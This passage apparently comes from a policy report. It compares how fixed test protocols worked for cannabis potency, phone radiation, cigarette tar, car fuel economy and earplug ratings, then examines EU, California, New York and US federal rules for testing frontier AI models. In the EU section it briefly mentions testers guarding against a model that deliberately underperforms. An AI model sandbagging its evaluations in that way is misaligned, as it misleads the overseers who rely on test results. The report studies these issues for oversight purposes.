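These laboratories had not tested identical samples, so some might have had customers with stronger plants. Jikomes and Zoorob therefore adjusted for the grower, the strain name and the date, and large differences remained. The adjustment isn't perfect, since growers choose their own strain names and may send their best plants to a favourite laboratory. But the laboratories with the highest THC figures for flower also had the highest figures for concentrates and for CBD, another compound in cannabis. This pattern seems much more likely to come from the laboratories' own practices than from chance differences among their customers.

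Differences in technique could produce such a habit without any dishonesty, but they don't easily explain a sudden jump in the number of results around 20% THC, a round number that shops and customers like. Zoorob (2021), in *The frequency distribution of reported THC concentrations of legal cannabis flower products*, found this jump after examining 142,000 products from Washington and 55,000 from Nevada. Rounding 19.6% up to 20%, or retesting a product until it reaches 20%, would create such a jump, whereas a laboratory that reads two points high would move all its results up by two points without creating one.

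Researchers have also bought cannabis and compared it with its label. *Uncomfortably high* (Schwabe, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) reported an average of about 15% THC in 23 samples from ten Colorado shops. About 70% of the labels gave a figure more than 15% above the measured one, according to The Conversation's *Lab tests show THC potency inflated on retail marijuana in Colorado*. *Commercial cannabis product testing* reported a median of 18.1% THC in 35 flower samples, against 23.1% on the labels. *Comparative analysis of metals, pesticides, mycotoxins, microbial contaminants and THC potency* found that 24 of 50 legal samples in Canada contained less than 80% of the THC on the label.

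University of Colorado Boulder's *Can weed labels be trusted* (2025) describes a study that found a smaller gap. Labels and measurements differed by only about 2% on average, although one product labelled 24% THC contained 16%. THC also breaks down with heat and air, so a packet may contain less after sitting on a shelf than it did when tested. Storage could explain part of the shortfall, but not the jump at 20%.

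### California's single method

In October 2021 California ordered its cannabis regulator to establish a standard method for testing potency by January 1, 2023. The regulator published a proposal in June 2022 and received hundreds of comments. It held three more rounds of comment and narrowed the method's scope from all cannabis products to dried flower, including pre-rolled joints with nothing added. Laboratories could keep using their own methods for edibles, drinks and concentrates.

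The method became compulsory on January 1, 2024, a year after the statutory date, according to the California Department of Cannabis Control's *Standard cannabinoid test method and operating procedures*. Laboratories could adjust instrument settings to suit their equipment, as long as the instrument separated the compounds well enough. They had to verify that they could run the method but did not have to validate it again.

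After a rule change, only 12 of California's 37 laboratories could test marijuana flower at the start of 2024, according to MJBizDaily's *Two-thirds of California marijuana labs can’t test flower after rule change* (2024). The number later rose to 26.

Median reported potency did fall, from 30.7% in December 2023 to about 28.5% by March 1, according to figures from the data firm Headset relayed by High Times. The plants are unlikely to have changed that much in three months. But the median had been falling for about six months, so the decline began before the method was compulsory. Many laboratories had also stopped testing flower, which would lower the median if they included those with the highest readings.

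Retests suggest that most of the inflation remained under the new method. Josh Swider and Erik Paulson, who work at a California testing laboratory, published their results on Beard Bros Pharms, an industry website. In six flower samples from late 2023, the labels were on average 43% higher than their measurements. In 34 samples that other laboratories had tested under the new method, the labels were on average 39% higher. Those labels averaged 30.4%, and the retests averaged 22.1%.

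Swider and Paulson compete with the laboratories they criticise. Other people supplied their later samples, which may therefore not be typical. Their own laboratory's results could also be too low. Still, all 34 labels were too high, and random error would have made some of them too low.

A cannabis lawyer told High Times that the method would end laboratory shopping. Josh Wurzer, president of one of the state's oldest laboratories, told Leafly that there were still "a million ways" to inflate a result. Wurzer seems to have been closer to the truth, since in June 2026 the regulator was still proposing rules to reduce the number of misbranded products that pass laboratory tests (California Department of Cannabis Control, *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking Action*, 2026).

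### Catching a laboratory that cheats

Enforcement increased after the common method was introduced. Four California laboratories lost their licences between December 2023 and September 2024, according to MJBizDaily's *Fourth California marijuana testing lab loses license as crackdown continues* (2024). The state accused one laboratory of retesting samples to get higher THC figures and of faking records for pesticide tests, neither of which a common method can prevent.

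The case against BelCosta Labs shows how hard such accusations are to prove. The state suspended its licence in April 2025. The California Department of Cannabis Control's *Notice of Immediate Suspension of Provisional License* (2025) says the state's reference laboratory retested a sample BelCosta had kept in reserve, along with product from a distributor, and found differences of more than 10% in THC.

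In July 2026 an administrative law judge found insufficient evidence that BelCosta, a California cannabis testing lab, had reported unreliable potency results. MJBizDaily's *California cannabis regulators' fraud case against testing lab unravels* (2026) reports that a state employee put samples in a non-sterile bag inside a backpack and drove them to a police station in a car trunk. The samples then spent 25 days in an evidence locker without temperature control. The judge did find smaller violations and ordered the state to license BelCosta on probation, subject to the regulator's review, but the company had already sold its equipment.

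The state had spent two years writing a protocol for the original test, but the retest needed one too, covering who collects the sample, how they store it and how soon someone tests it. Without that, if the two results differ, a regulator can't tell whether the laboratory was dishonest or the sample was left in a warm car.

### A limit on phone radiation before a common test

Mobile phones raised a different problem, because a phone could fail the test. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) first applied a radio-frequency exposure limit to phones in 1996. It caps the specific absorption rate (SAR), the power that body tissue absorbs, at 1.6 watts per kilogram, averaged over one gram of tissue.

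To measure the rate at which the body absorbs radio energy from a phone, a laboratory fills a model of a head or torso with fluid that has the electrical properties of tissue. It places the phone against the model, transmitting at full power. A mechanical arm then moves a probe through the fluid, and the laboratory uses the highest reading as the result.

The industry had no uniform procedure for testing phones against the limit when it was introduced. The FCC published guidance in 1997 but let manufacturers use other sound procedures. Laboratories differed in the fluid, the head model, the probe and the position of the phone, and a small change in position could change the result a lot.

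According to *Mobile Phone Health Issues*, a 2001 review by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, FCC officials thought this could in some cases leave a phone's true maximum 50% to 60% above or below its test result. They expected a uniform procedure to narrow the range to about 30% either way.

Suppose a phone passed with a measurement of 1.2 watts per kilogram. With an uncertainty of 60%, its true maximum could be 1.92, well over the limit. If the common procedure reduced the uncertainty to 30%, the true maximum could be at most 1.56, just under the limit.

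The FCC did not require manufacturers to allow for this uncertainty. It accepted any result within the limit, although it looked for procedures that tended to overestimate exposure. The FDA was stricter with microwave ovens, which had to meet the limit even after their makers allowed for measurement error. FCC officials drafting the phone guidance did not know about that rule until GAO raised it.

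The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) began writing a common procedure in February 1997, with staff from both agencies taking part. In 1999 the FCC threatened to impose a procedure if the IEEE committee did not hurry, but then held back its own revised guidance to wait for the committee. By 2001 the committee had agreed on the fluid and the phone positions but not on everything else. GAO asked whether the FCC could publish the parts already agreed, and officials said it could. The FCC later issued revised guidance, and the IEEE published its standard in 2003, seven years after the limit.

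The delay also made the reports harder to review. The FCC had one specialist to judge each manufacturer's procedure, and it could not hand SAR reviews to private certification bodies until there was a uniform test to apply.

### What a common method leaves unfixed

A common method makes results comparable, and a laboratory with unusually high figures can no longer excuse them by saying that it uses a different technique.

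Dishonesty needs a separate remedy. *Peer-review Blinded Assay Test (P-BAT)* proposes that cannabis laboratories retest each other's samples without knowing where they came from. A laboratory that gets high results on everyone's samples has a biased analysis or is cheating. If its blind result for a product is lower than the figure it first certified, someone may have picked the best buds for the original sample, a practice called hero sampling.

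Such checks need an organisation able to run them. Massachusetts began auditing potency labels in 2026 (Cannabis Equipment News, *Massachusetts Regulators to Begin Auditing THC Potency on Labels*, 2026). Oklahoma authorised a state quality assurance laboratory in 2023, but the laboratory still lacked full accreditation three years later (Martin, *Marijuana testing hampered by lack of consistency, lab shopping*, 2026).

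Laboratories that share a method can also agree on the wrong quantity, as with chlorpyrifos in tap water. In 2012 the GAO pointed out that the FCC did not test phones held directly against the body, where some people may use them and where exposure could exceed the limit.

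## Recognising when a fixed protocol has frozen practice

A common method can also freeze, staying in use after it has stopped measuring what matters. This happened to the tests behind cigarette tar ratings, car fuel economy figures in the United States and Europe, and earplug noise ratings.

None of these cases began with a legal duty to report results before a method existed. Cigarettes came closest, because companies published tar figures from several methods before the government chose one, but those figures were advertising claims that no law required. In the car and earplug cases, a method already existed when the legal duties began, so they show only how a fixed method can freeze practice. The FDA's short list of tobacco chemicals, still a draft after fourteen years, is a better example of both problems in one programme.

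### The smoking machine

In the 1950s, US cigarette makers advertised their brands as low in tar and nicotine without any standard test. In 1955 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, told them to stop making such claims without sound scientific proof. They carried on, which led to the "tar derby", in which companies competed on figures that smokers could not compare. The derby ended in 1960, when the industry agreed to stop advertising the figures, according to *Cigarette Testing and the Federal Trade Commission*, a history by Peeler, an FTC official.

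By 1966 the US Public Health Service thought that less tar probably meant less harm. That March the FTC told manufacturers they could advertise tar and nicotine figures again, so long as they used the Cambridge Filter method and made no health claims. The FTC opened its own testing laboratory the next year but still did not require anyone to print the numbers. It proposed such a rule in 1970 but shelved it when eight companies agreed among themselves to put the figures in their advertisements. Companies have had to send the FTC their results only since 1987, when it closed its laboratory, so the reporting duty came two decades after the method.

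A technician pushes a cigarette about 11 millimetres into a holder and lights it. The machine takes a 35-millilitre puff once a minute, as in the gentler ISO regimen, until the cigarette has burned down to a set length. A filter pad traps the particles in the smoke. The laboratory weighs them and subtracts the water and nicotine, and the remainder is the tar.

The FTC never thought that people smoked the way its test did. "No two human smokers smoke in the same way," it wrote in 1967. It wanted a fair comparison between brands. Someone who smoked a cigarette rated at 10 milligrams of tar and one rated at 20 in the same way would get half as much tar from the first.

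Manufacturers could lower the rating by putting tiny holes around the filter, which let in air and dilute the smoke. Suppose the holes make each puff half air. The machine's 35-millilitre puff then contains 17.5 millilitres of smoke, so the tar rating falls by about half. But a smoker who wants the usual dose of nicotine can take a 70-millilitre puff, puff twice as often, or cover the holes with lips or fingers. The machine doesn't make these adjustments, known as compensation, so a brand's rating can fall by half while its smokers take in almost as much tar as before.

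Tar ratings fell a long way. The average cigarette sold in 1954 yielded 37 milligrams of tar, and by 1981 cigarettes with 15 milligrams or less had 56% of the US market.

The FTC asked for comments on compensation in 1983, and Peeler writes that its effect on the test was clear by the mid-1980s. The American Heart Association pointed out that smokers of low-tar brands did not have less heart disease. Cigarette companies knew much earlier. In a statement included in the FTC's decision to withdraw its guidance (Federal Register, 2008), commissioner Jon Leibowitz cites company research from decades before indicating that people did not inhale less smoke from cigarettes with lower ratings. The companies had never shown this research to the FTC.

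The FTC backed the test until November 2008. In the 1980s this was defensible, because lung cancer deaths appeared to have fallen, possibly thanks to lower tar, and nobody had agreed on a better test. The FTC also lacked the scientific expertise to design one. It asked the National Cancer Institute for help in 1994 and proposed changes in 1997, but cigarette companies defended the existing method and health agencies wanted a broader review first. In 2001 that review found no evidence that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had benefited public health.

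The seven years after that are hard to excuse. The FTC still had no replacement when it stopped endorsing the test in 2008, so it could have done the same in 2001.

### Fuel economy in 1975 terms

In 1975 Congress required new US cars to achieve steadily higher fuel economy and set penalties for manufacturers whose fleets fell short. The U.S. Code's *Calculation of average fuel economy* requires EPA to test passenger cars with the procedures it used for model year 1975, which weight city driving at 55% and highway driving at 45%. EPA may use other procedures only if they give comparable results.

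EPA can therefore modernise the test, but it has to convert each new result into what the 1975 procedures would have shown. For example, newer test petrol contains 10% ethanol and has less energy per gallon, so EPA has to correct for the shorter distance a car travels on each gallon. The correction depends on R, the percentage by which fuel economy changes when the energy in the fuel changes by 1%. EPA set R at 0.6 in 1986 because engines of that period could not take full advantage of extra energy. It said then that R might rise as engines improved, but it never revised the figure.

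In 2024 EPA adopted a new value of 0.81. Farm and fuel groups went to court, arguing that the true figure for modern engines was close to 1. If they were right and the new fuel has 3% less energy, a car's measured fuel economy drops by 3%, but EPA's correction restores only about 2.4%. The car looks roughly half a percent less efficient than it is, so its maker has to improve it to meet the same official target.

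In *Texas Corn Producers v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2025), the court struck down EPA's figure of 0.81, which was based on tests of ten vehicles. Judge Smith wrote that EPA had ignored serious criticism of how it reached the figure. Eleven years after EPA announced the new test fuel, manufacturers were still using it to measure pollutants while using the old fuel to measure fuel economy.

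Congress sensibly exempted consumer information from the 1975 requirement, so EPA can give car buyers realistic figures and keep the older ones for compliance. *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high* (2017), from the research group International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), describes the US consumer figures as a very accurate picture of average driving.

### How Europe's driving cycle drifted from the road

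The official test for European cars ran them on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds called the New European Driving Cycle. The cycle dates from the 1980s and was not originally meant for measuring fuel consumption, according to an ICCT press release (2016). The EU began replacing it in 2017.

Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019), in *From Laboratory to Road*, compared official figures with records from about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. The records came from drivers' fuel logs, company fuel cards and road tests by magazines, among other sources. They expressed the results as carbon dioxide emissions, which rise and fall with the fuel a car burns, and calculated the gap as follows:

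gap = (real-world emissions − official emissions) ÷ official emissions

Across all their sources, the gap grew from 8% for cars new in 2001 to 39% for those new in 2017. The table gives their estimates for the average new EU car. Its real-world figures come from a German website where drivers log their fuel use, so the gaps in the table are slightly smaller than the overall ones.

| Year | Official emissions (g/km) | Real-world estimate (g/km) | Gap |
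|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2005 | 163 | 182 | 12% |
| 2009 | 146 | 172 | 18% |
| 2011 | 136 | 168 | 24% |
| 2013 | 127 | 166 | 31% |
| 2015 | 120 | 164 | 37% |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% |

Official emissions fell by 30% over the whole period, while real emissions fell by only about 10%.

In 2009 the EU set binding CO2 limits for new cars, with penalties for exceeding them. Official emissions had been falling by about 1% a year, and then fell by about 3% a year. But according to an ICCT fact sheet (2016), the gap between official and real-world emissions more than doubled between 2009 and 2015.

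Most of the growth came from the way manufacturers ran the test. The rollers have to resist the wheels as much as air and tyres would on a road, but manufacturers supplied the resistance figures, and independent testers got higher ones. In one study that Tietge and colleagues cite, these figures account for more than a third of the gap. In another, tolerances and loopholes in the laboratory procedure account for more than half, though the two shares may overlap. Some of the remainder comes from equipment, since air conditioning stays off during the test and systems that stop the engine at red lights save more fuel in the laboratory than on the road. Changes in how people drive do not explain the growth.

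A typical buyer spent about €400 a year more on fuel than the official figure implied. The gap also hurt manufacturers that reported realistic emissions, because they had to spend more to meet the same limit.

The gap stopped growing after 2015. Tietge and colleagues suggest that manufacturers may have used up the loopholes, or may have had less reason to look for more because they had already met the 2015 target.

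### Earplugs that an expert puts in

In 1972 Congress told EPA to require labels on products sold to reduce noise and to specify how to measure the reduction. EPA's 1979 rule did both for earplugs and earmuffs. The label shows a Noise Reduction Rating in decibels, based on a laboratory method that the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) published in 1974.

The laboratory tests ten people three times each, with and without the hearing protectors, to find the quietest sounds they can hear. The difference between the two conditions is the noise reduction. The calculation then subtracts two standard deviations to allow for variation between people, and another 3 decibels because workplaces have different kinds of noise. This looks cautious, and *EPA's proposed revision of hearing protector labeling*, an article in the trade magazine ISHN, notes that it implies more than 98% of wearers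 would get the labelled reduction.

Workers don't get the protection stated on the label, largely because the person running the test fits the protectors. eCFR's *Hearing Protective Devices* (1979), the government's online copy of the rule, permits only "Experimenter fit". A trained experimenter can seat a foam plug deep in the ear and adjust it for the best result, even if it is uncomfortable, while a worker starting a shift may just give it a quick push. The two standard deviations subtracted in calculating the rating cover differences among people whose plugs an expert has fitted, so they don't allow for poor fitting.

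EPA's *Product Noise Labeling Hearing Protection Devices* (2009) reports that three decades of field studies found only a weak match between hearing protectors' noise ratings and the protection typical users got. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, told its inspectors to halve the protectors' estimated noise reduction when comparing them with quieter machinery. In 1998 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a research agency, suggested cutting the ratings by 25% for earmuffs, 50% for foam earplugs and 70% for other earplugs. A rubber plug rated at 30 decibels would then count for only 9. EPA warned that these discounts rested on engineering judgement and could lead employers to choose protectors so strong that workers miss an alarm.

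EPA has been trying to update the rule since at least 2003, when it held a workshop on the subject. OHS Canada reported that a final rule was scheduled by the end of 2007. EPA published a proposal in August 2009 and still listed it as a proposal in November 2025. In August 2026, the rule in force still required the 1974 method, which ANSI had withdrawn and replaced years before.

Interested parties generally agreed that the rule needed updating but disagreed about how. ISHN's *Hearing experts to EPA* reports that the National Hearing Conservation Association called the existing method obsolete but asked for a different replacement from the one EPA had proposed, with ratings that reflected how both trained and untrained people wear the devices. A company quoted in Safety+Health's *Sound of confusion* said the proposal was "moving in the wrong direction" if EPA wanted more realistic ratings.

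Other agencies now encourage employers not to rely on the label alone. In January 2025 NIOSH's *Individual Fit-Testing Recommendation for Hearing Protection Devices* dropped the percentage discounts and advised employers to measure the protection each worker actually gets. OSHA's *Hearing Protector Fit Testing* (2026) calls this a best practice and acknowledges that workers rarely achieve the labelled rating. But it says that employers cannot use the individual results to decide which protectors to stock. For that they must still use one of the methods in OSHA's noise standard, and many employers use the label rating.

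### Five mechanisms and their signs

The simplest cause of frozen practice is a law that names a particular edition of a standard. EPA's earplug rule, for example, defines a test facility as a laboratory set up to run the 1974 method. Legislators have a good reason to name an edition, since otherwise a private committee could change a legal duty by publishing a new edition. An easily checked sign of freezing is that the law cites a standard its own publisher has withdrawn. Where the law permits equivalent results, as with US fuel economy, the sign is a correction factor that exists only to reproduce an old test's results.

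Firms also design products to do well on the test. In 1981 Brown & Williamson's Barclay cigarette received an official rating of 1 milligram of tar. Its filter had air channels that stayed open in the testing machine, but competitors said smokers' lips closed them. The FTC revoked the rating and estimated the true figure at 3 to 7 milligrams. A sign of such design is that test results improve faster than an independent measure does, especially when firms launch new models. The gap between the two grew this way for cars in Europe, rising sharply when manufacturers redesigned a car.

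A regulator may be putting continuity ahead of accurate measurement if it admits a problem with its method but cites old data as a reason not to fix it. In 1977 Lorillard, another cigarette company, asked the FTC to insert cigarettes less deeply into the machine when the standard depth would cover some of the ventilation holes. The FTC agreed that holes near the tip had made its ratings harder to compare, but it kept the standard depth. It said that a change would cause "a lack of continuity with previous test results", and that nobody had shown that the new depth was closer to how people smoke.

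Legal protection gives firms a reason to defend the method. Under the 1966 guidance, a company that advertised plain tar figures from the approved test would generally not break the law on deceptive advertising. Advertisements labelled the figures "per FTC Method". When the FTC proposed to withdraw the guidance, 27 of the 36 comments supported the proposal, many of them from doctors and health organisations, while all four major cigarette manufacturers objected. The sign to look for is firms citing the regulator's approval when someone questions the test's accuracy. Philip Morris told the Supreme Court that the FTC had required companies to disclose the ratings, but the FTC had never done so.

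Money already spent on equipment and testing probably contributes too, but these cases contain less evidence of it. The 2007 timetable for earplugs allowed a delay of perhaps a few years for manufacturers to retest their products and print new packaging. In 1987 the FTC closed its laboratory, mainly because of the cost, and then relied on an industry laboratory that used the same method. If people no longer argue about whether a new test is better, but only about who will pay for retesting, money is probably holding up the change.

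A deadline can overcome this. The 1979 earplug rule let manufacturers start with results from an even older method, published in 1957, but required them to retest those products within a year.

### What a fixed protocol protects

Philip Morris warned in 2008 that without a single test method there could be a new "tar derby", in which cigarette companies compete on tar claims. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the first tar derby did happen, in the 1950s. Smokers then couldn't have compared brands even if every company had been honest, because companies measured tar in different ways.

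A stable method also gives firms legal certainty. A car maker designs a model years before selling it, and a new test method could make a compliant design non-compliant. Cigarette companies argued that they could face two changes in quick succession because Congress might soon give the FDA control of testing, which it did the next year.

The best argument for fixed protocols is that they prevent convenient changes of method. Smith describes the 1975 fuel-economy clause as a guard against raising the standard through a "backdoor". Firms can also seek changes that favour them. The shallower insertion Lorillard proposed would have left more ventilation holes open and so lowered the ratings of the cigarettes affected. The FTC also asked for evidence about real smokers, and nobody provided any. Its refusal therefore looks better justified than its remark about continuity suggests.

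But comparability is useful only if the ranking holds outside the laboratory. NIOSH's old discounts would reduce an earmuff's rating from 24 decibels to 18 and a foam earplug's from 30 to 15, so a buyer who trusted the labels would probably choose the worse one. Legal certainty and protection against convenient changes are reasons to change a method slowly and in public, but they don't justify leaving a proposal unfinished for seventeen years.

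### Old tests and badly designed ones

The car figures suggest that old tests are not to blame for all of this. The US procedures are older than the European cycle, yet ICCT (2017) found that the gap between official and real-world emissions grew fastest in the EU between 2001 and 2014, and more slowly in the US. ICCT credits the independent testing of cars on US roads, which had been routine for years. The two markets also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't prove that independent testing made the difference, but it shows that an old test's results don't have to move far from real-world emissions.

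In Europe, the gap was 8% in 2001 and later grew by another 31 percentage points. The test hardly changed over that time, but the reward for exploiting weaknesses in its design grew, so both the original design and the 2009 limits contributed to the gap. The test's age mattered mainly because it gave manufacturers time to find the loopholes.

The tar test had a design fault from the start, because a machine that always puffs the same way cannot detect compensation. Ventilation holes near the tip then made the fault much worse. The US fuel correction is the clearest case of a test that simply became outdated, since 0.6 was a reasonable value for the engines of 1986. It is also the mildest case, as the court case concerned a difference of about half a percent.

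Earplug ratings have both problems, and each needs a different remedy. When EPA wrote its rule, the market consisted mostly of simple plugs and earmuffs. The method cannot measure newer devices that cancel noise electronically, so their makers can't sell them as hearing protectors. A regular review of the rule could have fixed that. But the fitting problem was there from the start. NIOSH published a field study of earplugs in 1978, a year before the rule, and by 1982 its research had shown that laboratory ratings overestimated the protection workers got. EPA needed to check the ratings against workplace results before requiring them on every packet.

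## What current AI testing laws require and leave undefined

The laws that require AI developers to test their models are too recent to have fixed testing practice in place, as the tar and earplug rules did. Most are still in the interim period. The European Union, California and New York require developers to assess dangerous models but don't give them a common test. The US federal government has built a test for a voluntary scheme but keeps it secret. Only China has published a test with question counts and pass marks, and it mainly measures whether a chatbot gives forbidden answers.

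### Europe's missing protocols

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. The law presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computational operations. Providers must evaluate these models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also red-team the models and document the results, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models.

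The duty began on August 2, 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027. No standardised protocols existed when the duty took effect. The drafters of the Act had expected this, so Article 55 lets providers rely on a code of practice until a harmonised European standard appears. A provider that follows neither has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

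The Code of Practice came out on July 10, 2025, a little over three weeks before the duty began. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Meta declined to sign, so it has to persuade the Commission that it complies by other means.

### What the Code of Practice specifies

The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. It sets conditions that a developer's own tests have to meet, but doesn't contain a test for any of these risks. It calls for "at least the state of the art" unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risk out.

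Some of these conditions settle specific choices in a test protocol. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers' practices with the Code, describes the rule on elicitation. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as likely misusers could, and match the model's expected use. They might adjust its computing effort, tools or prompts, or train it further on the task. They must also guard against a model that deliberately underperforms.

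The Code also requires independent outside evaluators to assess the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has made reasonable efforts to find qualified evaluators and failed. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) adds that these evaluators should get adequate access, for example to the model's internal workings and to the version with the fewest safeguards. That goes further than the 2023 US executive order did, but "adequate" could mean two days of access or two months.

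Validity and reproducibility also appear in the Code. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote an example of a developer's safety framework that follows the Code. It includes both properties, along with safety margins and open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Validity and reproducibility are the right properties to ask for, but a chemist would also expect a written method and a study with several laboratories to show that the method has them.

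The Code lets developers choose the tasks, the number of attempts, the scoring and the threshold at which a result becomes alarming. If two developers' models each solve a hacking task on 20% of tries, one developer could report 20% and the other could report 67% by counting any success in five tries, as some developers do. If the first developer set its threshold at 50% and the second at 70%, neither would reach its threshold.

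This was partly deliberate. In a statement published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, people who drafted the safety chapter say they assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. With so few, an official can read every report and ask about the number of tries. The drafters also wanted the AI Office to keep adding guidance as the technology changed. They worried that the 10²⁵ threshold would soon cover many more models than they had planned for, and questioning each developer individually works much less well with fifty companies than with ten.

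### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year the AI Office could only engage informally. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, get access to models for its own evaluations and require a developer to reduce a risk. Wilson Sonsini notes that in serious cases the office can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. ComplianceHub lists four grounds for a fine: breaking the rules for these models, failing to supply information or supplying misleading information, ignoring a measure the Commission has requested, and refusing access for an evaluation.

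Three of those grounds don't depend on having a test protocol. The Commission can easily establish that a company refused to hand over a document. Proving that a company's biological tests fell below the state of the art would be harder, because there is no agreed description of the state of the art. So the first fine seems much more likely to be for withholding information than for testing badly.

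The European Commission says its first tool of choice is "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff discuss a developer's methods with the developer. It held these dialogues before August and said they would continue. Wilson Sonsini adds that they may intensify, with formal powers available if they fail.

This is a sensible way to learn how firms test, and the office may well be collecting information that could be used to write a common protocol. But Article 55 makes what the office obtains confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether its dialogue with a developer led to twice as many biological tests or had no effect.

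### California's reports under each developer's own rules

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how the developer assesses catastrophic risk, including the thresholds it uses.

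When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it has to publish a transparency report. According to Latham & Watkins, the report includes the model's capabilities and intended uses, the results of risk assessments, outside evaluations and the steps taken to reduce risk. The developer carries out these risk assessments under its own framework.

*SB 53* also covers models that a company uses internally, perhaps months before release. It requires large developers to send summaries of their risk assessments for this internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. Developers also have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, according to BillTrack50.

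Only the state's Attorney General can sue a developer for publishing nothing, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaking its own framework. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year. The EU's maximum penalty for a company of that size would be €15 million.

Every framework has to cover the same subjects, but the tests are not standardised, so Brookings's description of the frameworks as standardised is accurate only for their headings. CalMatters reproduces the clause closest to a test protocol, which requires a developer to describe how it approaches incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practice. A developer could probably comply even if the approach it describes incorporates very little of them.

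An earlier version of SB 53 would have given the Attorney General power to make rules. The final version instead has the Department of Technology make recommendations to the legislature, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. So an agency can point out that the law is out of date, but it can't write a test method and require developers to use it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) makes this limit one of its main objections and argues that a federal law should let agencies set and enforce formal standards.

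SB 53 deliberately takes what a State Assembly committee called a "very light-touch" approach in its analysis of the bill, and supporters see the law as a way to collect evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe lawmakers as caught between acting too early, which could entrench bad policy, and acting too late. SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims.

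This is a good argument for early reporting, and one that Casper and his co-authors would recognise. Its weakness is in checking what developers report. Ziosi and colleagues concede that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", and they treat basic matters, such as how detailed the frameworks should be, as choices the state still has to make. A developer's claims are hard to verify if its framework doesn't commit it to anything exact.

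### An alleged breach of OpenAI's own framework

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as having high cybersecurity capability. The group argued that OpenAI's framework called for models at that level to have safeguards against their own misbehavior, and that OpenAI had released this one without them.

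OpenAI disagreed. It said its framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models with both high cyber capability and the ability to act independently for long periods.

OpenAI may well have been right about what it meant, but it had written the disputed sentence itself, could interpret it first, and could later change it if it published the new version with its reasons. Cigarette companies had less control because the FDA wrote its short list of chemicals, so a company could not have argued that it had intended "benzene" to mean something narrower.

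This arrangement also gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks. A developer that promises ten runs of each test, with named outside experts, can be sued if it does only nine, while a competitor that promises "appropriate testing" can't easily break its promise. Customers and journalists may push for specifics, since a vague framework reads badly, but a company's lawyers will notice that vague promises carry less legal risk.

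### New York adds a rule-maker

As passed by the legislature in 2025, New York's RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after agreeing on changes with the legislature. Her signing memorandum objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amended, weaker version on March 27, 2026.

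Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments to New York's RAISE Act brought it into line with California's law. Like California's, it now has a $500 million revenue threshold and requires the largest developers to publish a framework, follow it and report safety incidents. New York's requirements take effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million, and each later one up to $3 million.

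The amendment was an odd way to fix a lack of specificity, at least for testing. The amended law is clearer about which companies it covers and which documents they must provide, but it adopts California's reliance on methods that developers write for themselves.

New York kept a rulemaking power that California gave up. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, report that this power belongs to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. It is hard to predict how far the office's rules will address test methods, since a financial regulator has experience demanding documents from large companies but less experience judging biology experiments. Still, the office has some power to fill in the details, and the tobacco and microplastics cases suggest that such power works best with a deadline.

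### A secret benchmark for a voluntary scheme

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 gave federal agencies 60 days, until August 1, to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Wilson Sonsini notes that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

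The developer of such a model can then join a voluntary scheme that gives the government access to it for up to 30 days before release. No company has to submit a report. The order expressly rules out using this section to create mandatory licensing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

It is unclear whether the benchmark exists. On August 3 a White House official said that the voluntary framework was "complete by the deadline" and that discussions with industry about next steps were under way, according to The Next Web. The next day several technology companies travelled to Washington to review what Forlini (2026), writing in Fortune, called the current draft. Both statements could be true if the agencies had finished their version but were still willing to change it. However, the official was talking about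 the framework, which sets the rules for cooperation, and the benchmark is separate.

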